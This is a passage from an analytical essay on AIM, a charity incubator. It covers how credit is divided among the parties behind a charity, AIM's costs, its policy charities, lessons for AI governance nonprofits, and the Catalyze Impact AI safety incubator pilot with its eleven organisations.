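The incubator's share falls to 20%. Under the simple counterfactual method, it could still claim $1.8 million, or 60%, because the charity would have had that much less impact without it.

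An incubator with many good applicants gets a larger share of the credit. Suppose it could have replaced these founders with another team and still produced $2.4 million of good with the same donor. Its share rises back to $1 million, the founders' share falls to $0.4 million and the donor gets $1.6 million. Sempere gives a similar example about hiring. If one qualified person applies for a job, the employer and the applicant split the credit equally. If three equally good people apply, the employer gets 75% and each applicant about 8%.

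Savoie says that founders are the strongest predictor of how well a charity does, which means that the best ones are hard to replace. The more an incubator's results depend on exceptional founders, the more of the credit belongs to them, so AIM may not deserve most of it even though it turns down almost everyone who applies.

The shares also depend on how an analyst groups the parties. If a charity needs all of them, counting its two co-founders separately makes four parties instead of three, and the incubator's share falls from a third to a quarter. Sempere shows how much this can matter with an invented charity that, like Suvita, sends vaccination reminders. It spends $100,000, and 500,000 more people in an Indian state get vaccinated. If the state government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all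 of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 for the same work, at $2.20 each.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each wants the largest counterfactual impact, both will choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units. The world then gets 15 units instead of 20, and Sempere argues that sharing the credit avoids this. Critics object that dividing credit can also lead to bad decisions. If Bob has already put his $1,000 into the joint project and cannot take it back, Alice adds 15 units by joining him and only 10 by funding the other project. If she gives herself half the credit for the joint project, she will count only 7.5 units and make the wrong choice.

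Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Bob's money is then a settled fact, and that only people who can still change their minds should count as parties. Whether AIM's seed donors count is a matter of judgement, but they decide every year and respond to what AIM offers them, so their choices are rarely settled.

A large donor can often avoid dividing the credit. Good Ventures, for example, pays for much of AIM's work and could also fund the charities that come out of it. It can add up the total cost, including the founders' time, and compare the good done with what its best alternative would achieve. The Shapley value is more useful to a donor who funds only one of the parties, or to someone comparing impact reports from organisations that worked with the same people.

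### The average founder and the next one

AIM wants to launch about 20 charities a year, so it needs to know how much good each additional founder would do. Savoie thinks the top 20% of founders generate most of the impact, and roughly estimates that going from 30 founders a year to 50 might raise the total by only 20%. He based this judgement on AIM's experience and did not publish the data behind it.

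On his figures, 20 extra founders would add 20% of the original impact, or 1% each. The first 30 average 3.3% each, so an added founder would achieve about 30% as much as the average existing founder. Savoie called even this generous, because it assumes that the newcomers would be as strong as the existing founders outside the top ten, which AIM's past data suggest is uncommon. On that assumption, the 20 existing founders outside the top ten produce a fifth of the present total and the top ten produce the rest, so a founder in the top ten would have about eight times the impact of one outside it.

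The extra charities could do harm if they raised as much money as the first ones. Suppose the incubator in the first example launches ten more charities, which do 0.3 times as much good as the first ten, or $9 million. If they also spend $20 million that would otherwise have done $14 million of good, they do net harm. To do any net good, the ten would have to spend less than about $8.6 million in total, even before the incubator's own costs. This is possible if the weak ones close early and the money goes to one or two strong ones, which is roughly what AIM's trustees hope for. The case for growth therefore depends on how quickly weak charities close.

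AIM says it can predict which founders will do well. It has reported a correlation of about 0.7 between its vetting scores and charities' outcomes two years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would be remarkably high for a selection process, but if it comes from about 20 charities, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.4 and 0.9. AIM may also have given more help to the founders it rated highly, or judged their charities more kindly, either of which would raise the correlation.

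If the prediction is accurate, AIM's contribution is also smaller, because people whose success it can foresee from a few tests and interviews would probably have done well in other jobs. In the first example, raising the value of the founders' alternative from $3 million to $8 million cuts the incubator's impact by about half, from $7.9 million to $3.9 million.

### What AIM spends on each charity

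Charity Entrepreneurship spent £3,953,275 in the year to March 2025, according to its audited accounts. Of this, £1,969,975 was grants, mostly to charities AIM had incubated. The remaining £1,983,300 paid for AIM's own work, including about £1 million for staff and £505,000 for the direct costs of its programmes. AIM launched nine charities that year.

Ambitious Impact (AIM) did not divide its own costs between programmes in the accounts. It gave the incubation programme's share as 70% in its 2025 advert for a chief executive, but by then it had decided to close two other programmes, so the share in the year of the accounts was probably lower.

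| Share of AIM's own costs | Cost of the programme | Cost per charity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1.98 million | £220,000 |
| 70% | £1.39 million | £154,000 |
| 50% | £0.99 million | £110,000 |

The middle estimate is about $200,000 per charity. The nine charities also raised seed grants of about $144,000 each, so getting one started costs donors roughly $350,000.

These figures probably understate what the work costs, because AIM pays its staff little. No employee earned more than £60,000, and Savoie took the lowest salary, £35,000, according to the advert. AIM says its salaries do not reflect how much value people bring. If the staff could do twice as much good elsewhere as their pay suggests, that would add about £78,000 to the cost of each charity.

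Even so, AIM's own cost is not the main uncertainty. Its charities have raised an average of about $1.4 million each, so $200,000 is about 15% of that. If there is an 80% chance that a charity would not have existed without AIM, the charity has to do about 0.18 benchmark dollars more good per dollar than its donors' alternative to cover AIM's cost, and somewhat more to make up for the founders' time. A charity twice as good as the alternative would easily meet that threshold, but one that is only slightly better would not.

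### AIM's claims about itself

In the same advert, AIM wrote that it had incubated over 50 charities that "wouldn't otherwise have existed", which amounts to setting p to 100% in the formula. That is probably close to the truth for most of them, because AIM introduced many of the founders to each other and gave them an idea they had not been working on. AIM also publishes its research, so anyone could start one of its recommended charities without joining the programme. But some ideas, including the one on dual-use research, have waited years for founders. This suggests that a published report is rarely enough to get a charity started, though those may simply be the least attractive ideas.

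A charity that would not have existed without AIM can still have little counterfactual impact. Another group might have done the same work, or the founders might have done something else just as good. Some founders might have started a charity anyway a few years later, in which case AIM should claim credit only for the years it saved.

On its website, Charity Entrepreneurship estimates that a founder's career is worth about as much as donating $200,000 a year to effective charities, but it does not explain how it reached the figure. In June 2023 AIM put the value at $338,000 to $414,000 a year, and up to $1 million for founders who do exceptionally well. That range probably comes from the same estimate as the $380,000 AIM has published elsewhere. AIM said it had subtracted what founders would have achieved in another impactful job, but its description does not mention what donors would have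 funded instead.

An early AIM calculation shows one way to arrive at a figure like $200,000. Charity Entrepreneurship noted that GiveWell's four top charities had received $166 million between 2011 and 2015, or $8.3 million a year each. It gave its own new charity a 15% chance of reaching that level, for an expected $1.2 million a year. If each of those dollars did 16% more good than it would have done elsewhere, the gain would be $200,000 a year. Both inputs look optimistic now. Nearly two-thirds of the $166 million came in 2015 alone. At a 15% chance each, about seven of AIM's first 50 charities would eventually become GiveWell top charities, or perhaps four or five if we exclude animal charities and others that are ineligible. AIM's 2025 advert did not claim that any had become one, though many of its charities are still young.

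We can also work backwards from the claim to how good the charity would have to be. Savoie estimates that a typical charity needs about $2.15 million over its first five years, or $430,000 a year. If two co-founders each add $200,000 a year, the charity has to do $400,000 more good each year than its donors' money would have done elsewhere. If that money would otherwise have gone to benchmark charities, the new charity has to be nearly twice as good as they are. If both founders are instead claiming the same $200,000, because neither could have done the work alone, it has to be about one and a half times as good. At $380,000 per founder, the two figures are about 2.8 and 1.9 times. The best of AIM's charities may reach these levels, but it would be surprising if the average one did, given that about a fifth close.

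### Evidence that would settle it

The best test of the first claim would be to follow applicants whom AIM narrowly rejected. AIM scores everyone who reaches the later stages, so it could compare the last people it admitted with the first it turned down, who should be similar in ability. If half of the admitted group and 5% of the rejected group had founded a charity five years later, the programme would be responsible for about 90% of the charities founded by the admitted group. AIM could make the comparison fairer by using a lottery to choose among some applicants with nearly equal scores.

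A study like this would be much better at measuring whether people start charities than how good those charities are. A few outstanding charities produce most of the impact, and a sample of a hundred people might include one or none. The study would also cover only borderline candidates, so it would miss the top founders, who might have started something anyway. AIM sends promising applicants it rejects to jobs at other charities, so some of them will do well partly because of AIM. Still, the 2019 finalists have had seven years to do something else, and finding out what they did would not take long.

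AIM already has some evidence of what its founders gave up, because they compared their career options when they applied. It could use those comparisons to check how many founders had another high-impact job as a realistic option.

Neither the advert nor the website cites any follow-up of rejected applicants to support these claims. The nearest thing to an outside check is a project in which the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) helped AIM develop a standard way of estimating its charities' cost-effectiveness. IPA's *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities* describes the method, which was developed through three case studies and is meant partly for assessing the whole programme. Reliable estimates would improve the figure for V, but AIM would still need separate evidence on what the founders and donors would otherwise have done.

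Other organisations have begun to work on the question of what donors would have done otherwise. *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving*, a webinar that Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving scheduled for August 2026, was about a standard method for groups that report "money moved". Its organisers warned that this total overstates a group's contribution if donors would have given the same amount to equally effective charities anyway. The same is true of the $68 million that AIM's charities have raised. Before each round, AIM could ask the Seed Network's donors where their money would go if they turned down every proposal.

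## Whether policy charities are a model for AI governance nonprofits

AIM's policy charities are its closest comparison for AI governance groups, which also work mainly by changing what governments do. LEEP is the best known, but AIM has launched several others, with mixed results. Credit is hardest to divide for changes in government policy, because officials, politicians, other campaigners and foreign lenders may all have contributed.

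### Alcohol, tobacco and syphilis tests

The Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions came out of AIM's 2021 programme with a $63,000 seed grant and a plan to persuade Sri Lanka's government to raise alcohol taxes. In *Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions*, Charity Entrepreneurship forecast that the charity could avert 25,700 DALYs at $128 each. The government and the United Nations Development Programme agreed to write an "investment case" for the tax. The charity then joined RESET Alcohol, a $15 million initiative on alcohol taxes in six countries, funded by GiveWell. It and its partners secured about $800,000 a year for two and a half years.

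The government raised alcohol taxes by 20% in mid-2023 and another 14% in January 2024. ADIC's *Alcohol Taxation Trends in Sri Lanka* (2026), a fact sheet from a campaign group in Colombo, reports that after the first rise, sales fell by 8.3 million litres of pure alcohol compared with 2022, and tax revenue rose by 11.6 billion rupees.

AIM's charity can claim only a small part of the credit for this. After Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) urged it to raise taxes, including those on alcohol, as part of a rescue deal. *The Journey Towards Sri Lanka's Transformative Alcohol Tax Reforms* (Selladurai and De Seram, 2025) describes how ADIC and its allies held the government to this advice with a media campaign, a poll showing 75% support for higher alcohol taxes, and more than 280 activists across 15 districts. It credits RESET Alcohol's support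 but does not mention AIM's charity. Charity Entrepreneurship says the seed grant was "crucial" to Sri Lanka's selection for RESET. That is plausible, but the IMF would have asked for the tax either way.

The tax may not explain the whole fall in sales either. According to ADIC, the next increases, of 14% and 6%, cut sales by only another 430,000 litres, about a twentieth of the first fall. People had less to spend in 2023 because of the economic crisis, so they would probably have bought less alcohol even without the tax. In 2025 production rose again, by 5% for beer and 17% for spirits. ADIC blames the lack of any tax adjustment since early 2024, although Newsnow's *World Alcohol Free Day* dates the 6% rise to January 2025. Either way, a tax gradually loses its effect if it does not keep up with incomes and prices.

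Concentric Policies, launched in 2023, works on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks in Liberia and Guinea-Bissau. In 2024 it helped stop an executive order in Liberia that would have cut alcohol and tobacco taxes, according to its update in a collection published by Ambitious Impact. The charity estimated the cost at $192 per DALY averted, counting only alcohol. This is within the $50 to $300 it had forecast for a tobacco tax pilot, though it achieved something different from what it had planned.

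Concentric Policies had two staff and spent about $80,000 in its first year. It counted only two years of benefit because Liberia planned to replace the tax, and it claimed little of the credit because the IMF was also involved. It forecast that its other work would cost $18 to $51 per DALY, which would make it several times more cost-effective than the result it had already achieved.

Those forecasts depend on governments enforcing their laws. Liberia's excise revenue from tobacco imports fell from over $3 million in 2013 to $6,000 in 2023 because tax is paid on almost none of the tobacco sold there. Guinea-Bissau had passed large tax rises in 2022 but not implemented them. Higher rates would achieve very little without enforcement, so Concentric asked Guinea-Bissau to apply the 2022 law and aimed to get tax paid on a quarter of Liberia's tobacco market.

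Liberia has since gone further with an act, approved on 24 March 2026, that increased the duties on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks, according to RegFollower. The rates will also rise automatically each year with inflation and economic growth (Liberia Revenue Authority's *Important Revenue Notice*), which should prevent the erosion that Sri Lanka has seen. It is unclear whether Concentric influenced the act.

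Healthy Futures Global probably has the clearest result. It helps governments add a syphilis test, which costs about $1, to routine pregnancy check-ups. In a pilot in the Philippines, the share of women tested rose from 14% to over 96%, and the health department agreed to extend the scheme nationwide from 2025. The charity estimates a cost of $140 per DALY. The department was already running the check-ups, so it only had to add the test and an injection for those who needed it.

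### Broader requests

ARMoR, the antibiotics charity, had a harder task. It wants the EU to adopt the subscription payments that AIM recommended, which would require the European Parliament and national governments to agree. In ARMoR's first year, the Parliament added the charity's ideas on subscriptions and on access for poorer countries to its position. In late 2025, ARMoR estimated a greater than 50% chance that the final law would include an EU subscription model.

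The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Turning the Tides on AMR* (March 2026) listed the EU's incentive as a "transferable data exclusivity voucher". This gives a company that develops a new antibiotic extra protection from competition, which it can use for another medicine or sell. The voucher seems to have become the EU's main incentive. If so, the EU now rewards new antibiotics, as ARMoR wanted, but not by the method ARMoR argued for.

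Policy charities' cost-effectiveness figures can also depend heavily on whose money the analyst counts. ARMoR's estimate of $220 per DALY includes government spending, and it falls below $2 when the analyst counts only the charity's costs (Charity Entrepreneurship's *Alliance for Reducing Microbial Resistance*).

An earlier AIM charity, from the 2022 programme, tried to make European governments' aid spending more cost-effective. It met politicians in several countries, and two Dutch parties put one of its requests in their manifestos. But its meetings did not lead to decisions, and it closed in May 2024. Hundreds of organisations were already competing for the same budgets, and neither founder had worked in development. Its director admitted that its briefings had not been detailed enough. Animal Policy International got a request about imported animal products into the New Zealand Green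 Party's manifesto before the 2023 election, but the party went into opposition after the vote.

AIM launched three more policy charities in April 2025, and their reported figures are still forecasts:

- The Radius Institute for Road Safety promotes evidence-based road safety policies. AIM's research had favoured better speed limits in Pakistan, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Road Traffic Safety* (2022).
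- The Lead-Acid Battery Recycling Initiative (LABRI) received $134,800. In its first year it planned to find a partner government, measure the harm from unsafe recycling in at least two countries and model the effect of improvements (Charity Entrepreneurship's *LABRI*).
- The Institute for Development Innovation received $171,000. It offers Indian state leaders a menu of more effective welfare schemes, polls voters about them and helps to put them into practice, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Institute for Development Innovation*.

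Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees' Annual Report* forecasts a cost of $12 per DALY for LABRI and under $4 for the Indian institute. Both are far below the $192 and $140 that Concentric and Healthy Futures estimate for changes that governments have made or agreed to. Indian states spend over $100 billion a year on welfare, so a tiny improvement could justify the forecast, but the aid charity's founders had the same hope. The Indian institute has at least considered what the aid charity lacked, because polling gives politicians a reason to act.

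### What the successes share

LEEP, Healthy Futures and the two tax charities all made requests that an official could carry out without designing anything new. LEEP asked for a limit of 90 parts per million, and Healthy Futures asked for a test at the first check-up. The aid charity's request covered a whole budget, and the charity kept changing the details.

Policy charities also had existing policies to copy. When Charity Entrepreneurship recommended a new charity to work on taxing sugary drinks, it pointed out that 44 countries already have such a tax and that the World Health Organization recommends it. It acknowledged that the evidence is strong for the tax's effect on how much people drink but more limited for its effect on their long-term health. LABRI has less to copy, and AIM warned its founders to expect "high levels of uncertainty" about both what to do and how much good it did.

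A cheap measurement helps a policy charity raise a problem and check the result. LEEP tested a few dozen cans of paint, and Healthy Futures could count tests. Concentric could look up Liberia's excise receipts, which showed the problem without any research.

In most cases, officials already wanted the change or had accepted it in principle, but lacked the staff, data or money to carry it out. Malawi had a lead limit it did not enforce, and Guinea-Bissau had a tax law it did not apply. In Sri Lanka and Liberia, the IMF gave finance ministries another reason to act.

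LEEP's work was easier because paint companies could switch ingredients at a modest cost and put up little opposition, but weak opposition may not be essential. The alcohol industry in Sri Lanka argued that higher taxes would increase illegal sales, and Liberia's Ministry of Health has discussed the tobacco industry's interference in policy. Both countries raised their taxes anyway, but the charities had the IMF as a powerful ally, and most of the other campaigners in Sri Lanka were active there before AIM's charity.

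### AI laws against the same list

California is a good test of how much a precise request matters. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans before training and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

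The narrower request won, although the veto and an expert report that Newsom commissioned after it had also changed the politics by then.

There is now also a law to copy. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to make it much more like California's law. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

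There is less evidence for copying AI laws than for copying an alcohol tax or a limit on lead in paint. Researchers have studied lead and alcohol for decades, so a country that copies those laws can predict roughly what it will gain. Nobody yet knows how many AI accidents a reporting law prevents, so a charity that copies California's text avoids drafting its own but still has to guess at the benefit.

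Outsiders can check at little cost whether AI companies keep their written commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a model, and published it some weeks later. Anyone online could see that it was missing, and that August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Such a check costs as little as testing paint for lead, but it is less useful, because a paint test detects the poison itself while a missing document shows only that outsiders cannot judge the model.

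Many officials are short of capacity, especially in Europe. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. Officials' willingness to act varies more. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so a charity working with an American state might have to prepare for a lawsuit from the federal government.

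The comparison between policy charities and AI governance nonprofits is weakest in the opposition they face. Leading the Future, a group of political committees opposed to strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, over 20 times what LEEP spent that year. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

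The industry's money has not always decided AI policy. In mid-2025 several large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Paint manufacturers were divided too, and LEEP made progress by starting with those willing to switch to lead-free paint.

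### Which requests resemble lead paint

The table compares four requests that an AI governance charity might make.

| Request | Precision | Something to copy | Cheap check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High: a definition and a deadline | California, New York, EU | Partial, since most reports are confidential | Few places where another law would add much |
| Procurement rules | High: a clause in a contract | US federal guidance of April 2025 | Good where contracts are public | Covers only what governments buy |
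| Help for regulators | High: staff, training or test methods | Technical assistance in health | Good: posts filled, deadlines met | The helpers need rare expertise |
| Limits on training | Mixed: a computing threshold is precise, but the right level is unknown | No established limit | Poor without access to developers' records | Costs to companies and rivalry between countries |

Helping regulators is the AI governance work that looks most like LEEP's. In Malawi, LEEP offered the Bureau of Standards evidence and technical help that it did not have. An AI governance charity could similarly ask a new national authority what it lacks, then supply model reporting forms, train staff to read safety evaluations, or pay for a specialist for a year. It could then track what the authority did afterwards.

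LEEP keeps its costs low by making the same request in many countries, but this method has less to offer for AI incident reporting. LEEP can repeat its work in 40 countries because each one has its own paint factories and its own children to protect. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most powerful AI models. Once California and the EU require reports from them, a similar law in a thirtieth country would mostly produce copies of the same reports.

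Limits on training fail most of the tests. A charity cannot buy a sample of a training run and test it, as it can with paint. Officials in one country may also fear that a limit would only move the work abroad, whereas a limit on lead in paint protects children in Malawi whatever the neighbouring countries do. Training limits may still be the most valuable request on the list if the risks are as large as some researchers think, but policy charities provide very little evidence about how to win them.

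### Two new AI governance groups

Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, a small American group. Beckstead had been a grantmaker on risks from advanced technology, and Woodside had worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project was one of three outside sponsors of SB 53. In California, a sponsor helps write a bill and gather support for it.

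This is about as good a result as a new policy group can expect, but its share of the credit is hard to work out. Senator Wiener had already tried to pass an earlier bill, which the other two sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored. Newsom's expert group had recommended more transparency and incident reporting. If California would have passed a similar law a few months later without the new group, the group can take credit only for the earlier passage and any improvements it made to the text. The law's effect is also hard to judge from outside, because the state is not due to publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports until 2027.

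ControlAI, founded in 2023 and led by Andrea Miotti, made a larger request. It campaigned around that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, then began briefing politicians one at a time. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Britain has not passed such a law. Parliamentary support can be a necessary step, as it was for ARMoR, but the aid charity closed despite securing meetings and manifesto promises. ControlAI's backers would need to see the support lead to a bill.

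Both groups began with people who already knew the field, unlike most AIM charities.

### Should AI governance groups copy the method?

The first argument for copying the policy charity model is its low cost. Concentric spent $80,000 in the year it helped to stop a tax cut, and ARMoR's whole EU campaign for 2026 was due to cost $90,000. A few similar attempts in AI governance would cost little compared with what either side already spends on lobbying. Founders must also name an official, a rule and a date, so they find out fairly quickly whether they are failing.

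ARMoR provides some evidence that new founders can earn credibility in a technical field. Within about two years, the World Bank and the Novo Nordisk Foundation had commissioned work from it. ARMoR concluded that policy change depends partly on luck, so a group should prepare for several opportunities at once. It also found that its contacts and reputation carry over to related policies. If that is right, an AI group could start with something modest, such as procurement rules, and use the contacts and reputation it gains to ask for a larger change later.

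One objection is that AIM's successes depended on conditions a charity can't create, since the IMF was pushing for the taxes in both Sri Lanka and Liberia. This objection is weaker for charities that help European regulators, because EU deadlines force national governments to act whether or not they are ready. It applies much more to American federal policy, where the administration has been pushing against state laws.

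Critics can also object that the method favours whatever is easy to win. A group might win ten reporting rules that produce reports nobody reads, and politicians might then think they have dealt with the problem. Defenders reply that regulators cannot enforce a strong rule without information and staff, so the modest requests have to come first. Liberia's tobacco tax supports this argument, because the rate hardly mattered while almost nobody paid the tax. But the argument assumes there is time to build up gradually, which people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years will reasonably doubt.

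The shortage of suitable founders is harder to address. After three years, AIM was still looking for founders with enough standing to run its dual-use research charity. An AI governance charity that wants to help regulators would need similarly experienced people, who could usually find well-paid work with an AI company. AIM's stipends and seed grants might not be enough to attract them. ARMoR suggests there are exceptions, but AIM's usual salaries would make them rarer.

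A group that copies the method should decide before it starts what would count as failure, as the Maternal Health Initiative did with contraceptive use. An incident-reporting group could check whether, within two years, a regulator had changed a rule, opened an investigation or warned other developers because of a report it would not otherwise have received.

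## Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organisations, and it took AIM's programme as its template. In its first notice to applicants, it proposed a pilot "similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's program". The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and produced eleven organisations. Catalyze kept AIM's pairing of founders, its mentoring and its network of seed donors. It dropped the research that AIM does to choose ideas, and expected founders to bring a research direction or join someone who had one.

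### Too few organisations

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze in 2023. She had recently finished a degree in governance, economics and development, and had led the volunteers behind TEDx events at Leiden University. She had also reached the last round of AIM's selection process, in about the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants, but apparently did not get a place.

When she advertised for a co-founder in spring 2023, Catalyze Impact intended to support independent researchers, who work alone on grants, rather than incubate organisations. It estimated that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing technical AI safety research, because research organisations had few vacancies and found it hard to grow. People who had trained for the work often had to choose between working independently, doing a PhD in another field and taking a job that made AI more capable. Catalyze planned to make independent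 research easier through coaching, peer groups, fiscal sponsorship and help with fundraising.

Within months Catalyze Impact had switched to starting organisations. It still saw the shortage of jobs as the problem, but it now argued that independent research would never attract senior people with a mortgage and a family. It chose the incubator after comparing dozens of ways to build up the field, much as AIM compares ideas for charities, but it did not use this method to choose what its founders would work on.

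*AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications for fellowships at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who find work in the field is growing 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, applications would rise nearly sixfold and the number of working researchers would about double. The essay, written by one of the people who run MATS, acknowledges a conflict of interest and concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraints. But a surplus of applicants could also mean that many of them are not good enough to hire.

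In a long comment under Catalyze Impact's notice on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that a shortage of organisations was a reason to create more. The commenter agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organisations, but argued that starting one does not necessarily improve the world and that an incubator cannot necessarily cause the right ones to start. In the commenter's view, the most valuable organisations are probably among the hardest to create. If an incubator makes every kind easier to start, most founders will still choose the easy and popular kinds, because those already have jobs, funders and accepted measures of success. The commenter supported the programme but advised Catalyze to build a great organisation slowly rather than a mediocre one quickly. Catalyze thanked the commenter and promised to consider the suggestions.

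Another reader asked how Catalyze would avoid launching the next big AI company, arguing that the leading ones had all begun as attempts at AI safety. Someone else disputed this history, pointing out that Anthropic had always planned to build large models. Catalyze said it would choose founders who cared about safety and help them pick a legal structure, investors and board members that would keep the organisation to its purpose. A third reader suggested that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organisation for a billion dollars, so that nobody would gain from making it worth more than that.

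### Raising the money

Kay Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád joined Bos. Kozaronek had done AI safety research and co-founded a small research group, and Szórád had 15 years of experience running businesses. They drew up a budget of $635,000 for 20 participants over three months. More than half would go directly to the participants, for housing in London, travel, lunches and a stipend of about $2,400 a month. They hoped to start in early 2024 and were willing to run a smaller version for $260,000.

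Catalyze Impact raised money slowly. The grant programme Lightspeed gave $30,000 in August 2023, and about $16,000 came through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and publicly explain their reasons. One Manifund donor, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, had seen many MATS alumni who wanted to start an organisation but had no business experience and few possible co-founders, and he knew of nobody else planning an incubator for them.

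Kidd also had doubts. Bos and Kozaronek had little experience of building organisations, and nobody on the core team had much experience of making AI safety grants. There might not be enough strong researchers to lead many new groups, and some of the groups might speed up AI development. He advised Catalyze to test a small version first. Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and expected MATS to benefit if its alumni founded organisations, so he was not a disinterested supporter. But he declared these interests, and his reservations are more specific than most of what funders have published about AIM.

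By spring 2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000, a fifth of its original budget and half of its stated minimum. It decided to run an "adjusted" version anyway. It had meanwhile been practising on real cases, including a week-long product design sprint with a new organisation that tests AI models. The start date slipped to November.

### The pilot, step by step

Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025) reports that more than 200 people applied, more than AIM drew for its own first cohort. The eleven organisations named 16 founders in total, about one for every dozen applicants.

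AIM asks for no particular background. Catalyze did, and Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* described three kinds of founder:

- technical people, who had done AI safety research or something close to it
- generalists, who could handle finance, law and hiring or had founded something before, and who understood AI safety about as well as someone who had taken an introductory course
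- all-rounders, with some of both

Every applicant also had to believe that preventing severe harm from AI is a priority. Catalyze hoped to match the researchers with the generalists, whereas AIM mostly pairs able generalists with each other.

The biggest change was that, under Catalyze's funding proposal, the ideas would come from applications. Staff would pick promising research directions and show them to a panel of outside experts with differing opinions. The panel would consider whether a proposal had a clear path to impact, whether the organisation could grow, and how promising the idea seemed overall. The later call for applications did not mention a panel, so the pilot may have used a simpler check.

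Even the full version would have been much less thorough than AIM's research, because Catalyze's experts would have seen only the directions that applicants brought, without a cost-effectiveness estimate for any of them. AIM can also reject a bad idea without losing a good founder, whereas a researcher who applied to Catalyze with a poor plan would have had to join somebody else's or drop out. The advantage of Catalyze's approach is that founders who bring their own ideas already know the problem well, and the founders of AIM's dual-use research charity would also have needed that knowledge.

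Pairing worked much as it does at AIM. In November and December 2024, participants worked together online on short projects, which let them try each other out as co-founders while developing the research proposals. Catalyze then added a checkpoint, where participants decided whether to commit to a co-founder and Catalyze decided whether each team should go on to the second phase.

That phase took place in January 2025 in London, at the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace for AI safety groups. Catalyze had planned two months in person but held only one, which was still about twice as long as AIM's participants spend in London. The founders worked on their organisations full time, held office hours with mentors and met researchers and funders who work nearby. AIM pays its participants a stipend by default, while Catalyze offered one on request.

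The pilot ended with a funding round in early February, for which Catalyze Impact had set up two networks. One of them, the Seed Funding Circle, closely resembles AIM's Seed Network and is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year to nonprofits. It meets about twice a year, and the target grant size is $50,000 to $300,000. Donors are expected to spend 2 to 10 hours on each round but do not have to give anything. A round has three to six proposals, so a donor might spend between 20 minutes and a little over three hours per proposal.

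That is very little time to judge a technical research plan, especially without a report like AIM's. Catalyze therefore let donors delegate their decisions to independent experts in AI safety. This may be better than AIM's arrangement, as long as the experts are not close colleagues of the founders, which is hard to guarantee in such a small field.

Catalyze's second network, the Investor Network, has no counterpart in AIM's charity programme. It is for people and firms that can invest at least $20,000 a year in start-ups, and Catalyze promoted it with a projection that the market for technology to make AI safe to use would reach $276 billion by 2030. Catalyze let founders in the same cohort start either a nonprofit or a company, whereas AIM kept the two apart.

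### The eleven organisations

Catalyze Impact's cohort announcement gave each organisation's plans and the funding it sought. The table's last column adds what Catalyze, funders and others reported about the organisations later in 2025.

| Organisation | Purpose | Money sought | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Tests whether safeguards hold when an AI system tries to get round them | $400,000 | $15,000 from the Seed Funding Circle |
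| Unnamed company led by Jacques Thibodeau | Uses AI agents to automate safety research | $400,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal Research, which raised $110,000 |
| TamperSec | Builds secure boxes that detect tampering with AI hardware | Up to $2 million | Backed by venture capital |
| Netholabs | Records the brains of mice, as a step towards emulating whole brains | Not stated | |
| More Light | Protects people who report wrongdoing at AI companies | $700,000 | |
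| Lyra Research | Uses AI agents to automate safety research | $100,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal Research |
| Luthien | Turns research on AI safeguards into software that companies can use | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 from the Seed Funding Circle |
| Live Theory | Develops research methods and tools that adapt to their context | $100,000–500,000 | $128,000 recommended by a large funder |
| Anchor Research | Studies how AI agents behave over days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | |
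| Aintelope | Simulates brain-like social instincts in AI agents | 475,000, currency not stated | |
| AI Leadership Collective | Runs fellowships for employees who want to make their AI companies safer | $264,000 | Co-founder raised seed money for a communications project |

Three of the eleven organisations were companies, and eight were nonprofits or leaning towards becoming nonprofits. Several were already under way. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full time since September 2024 with support from three other backers, and Live Theory already had about four people giving it much of their time.

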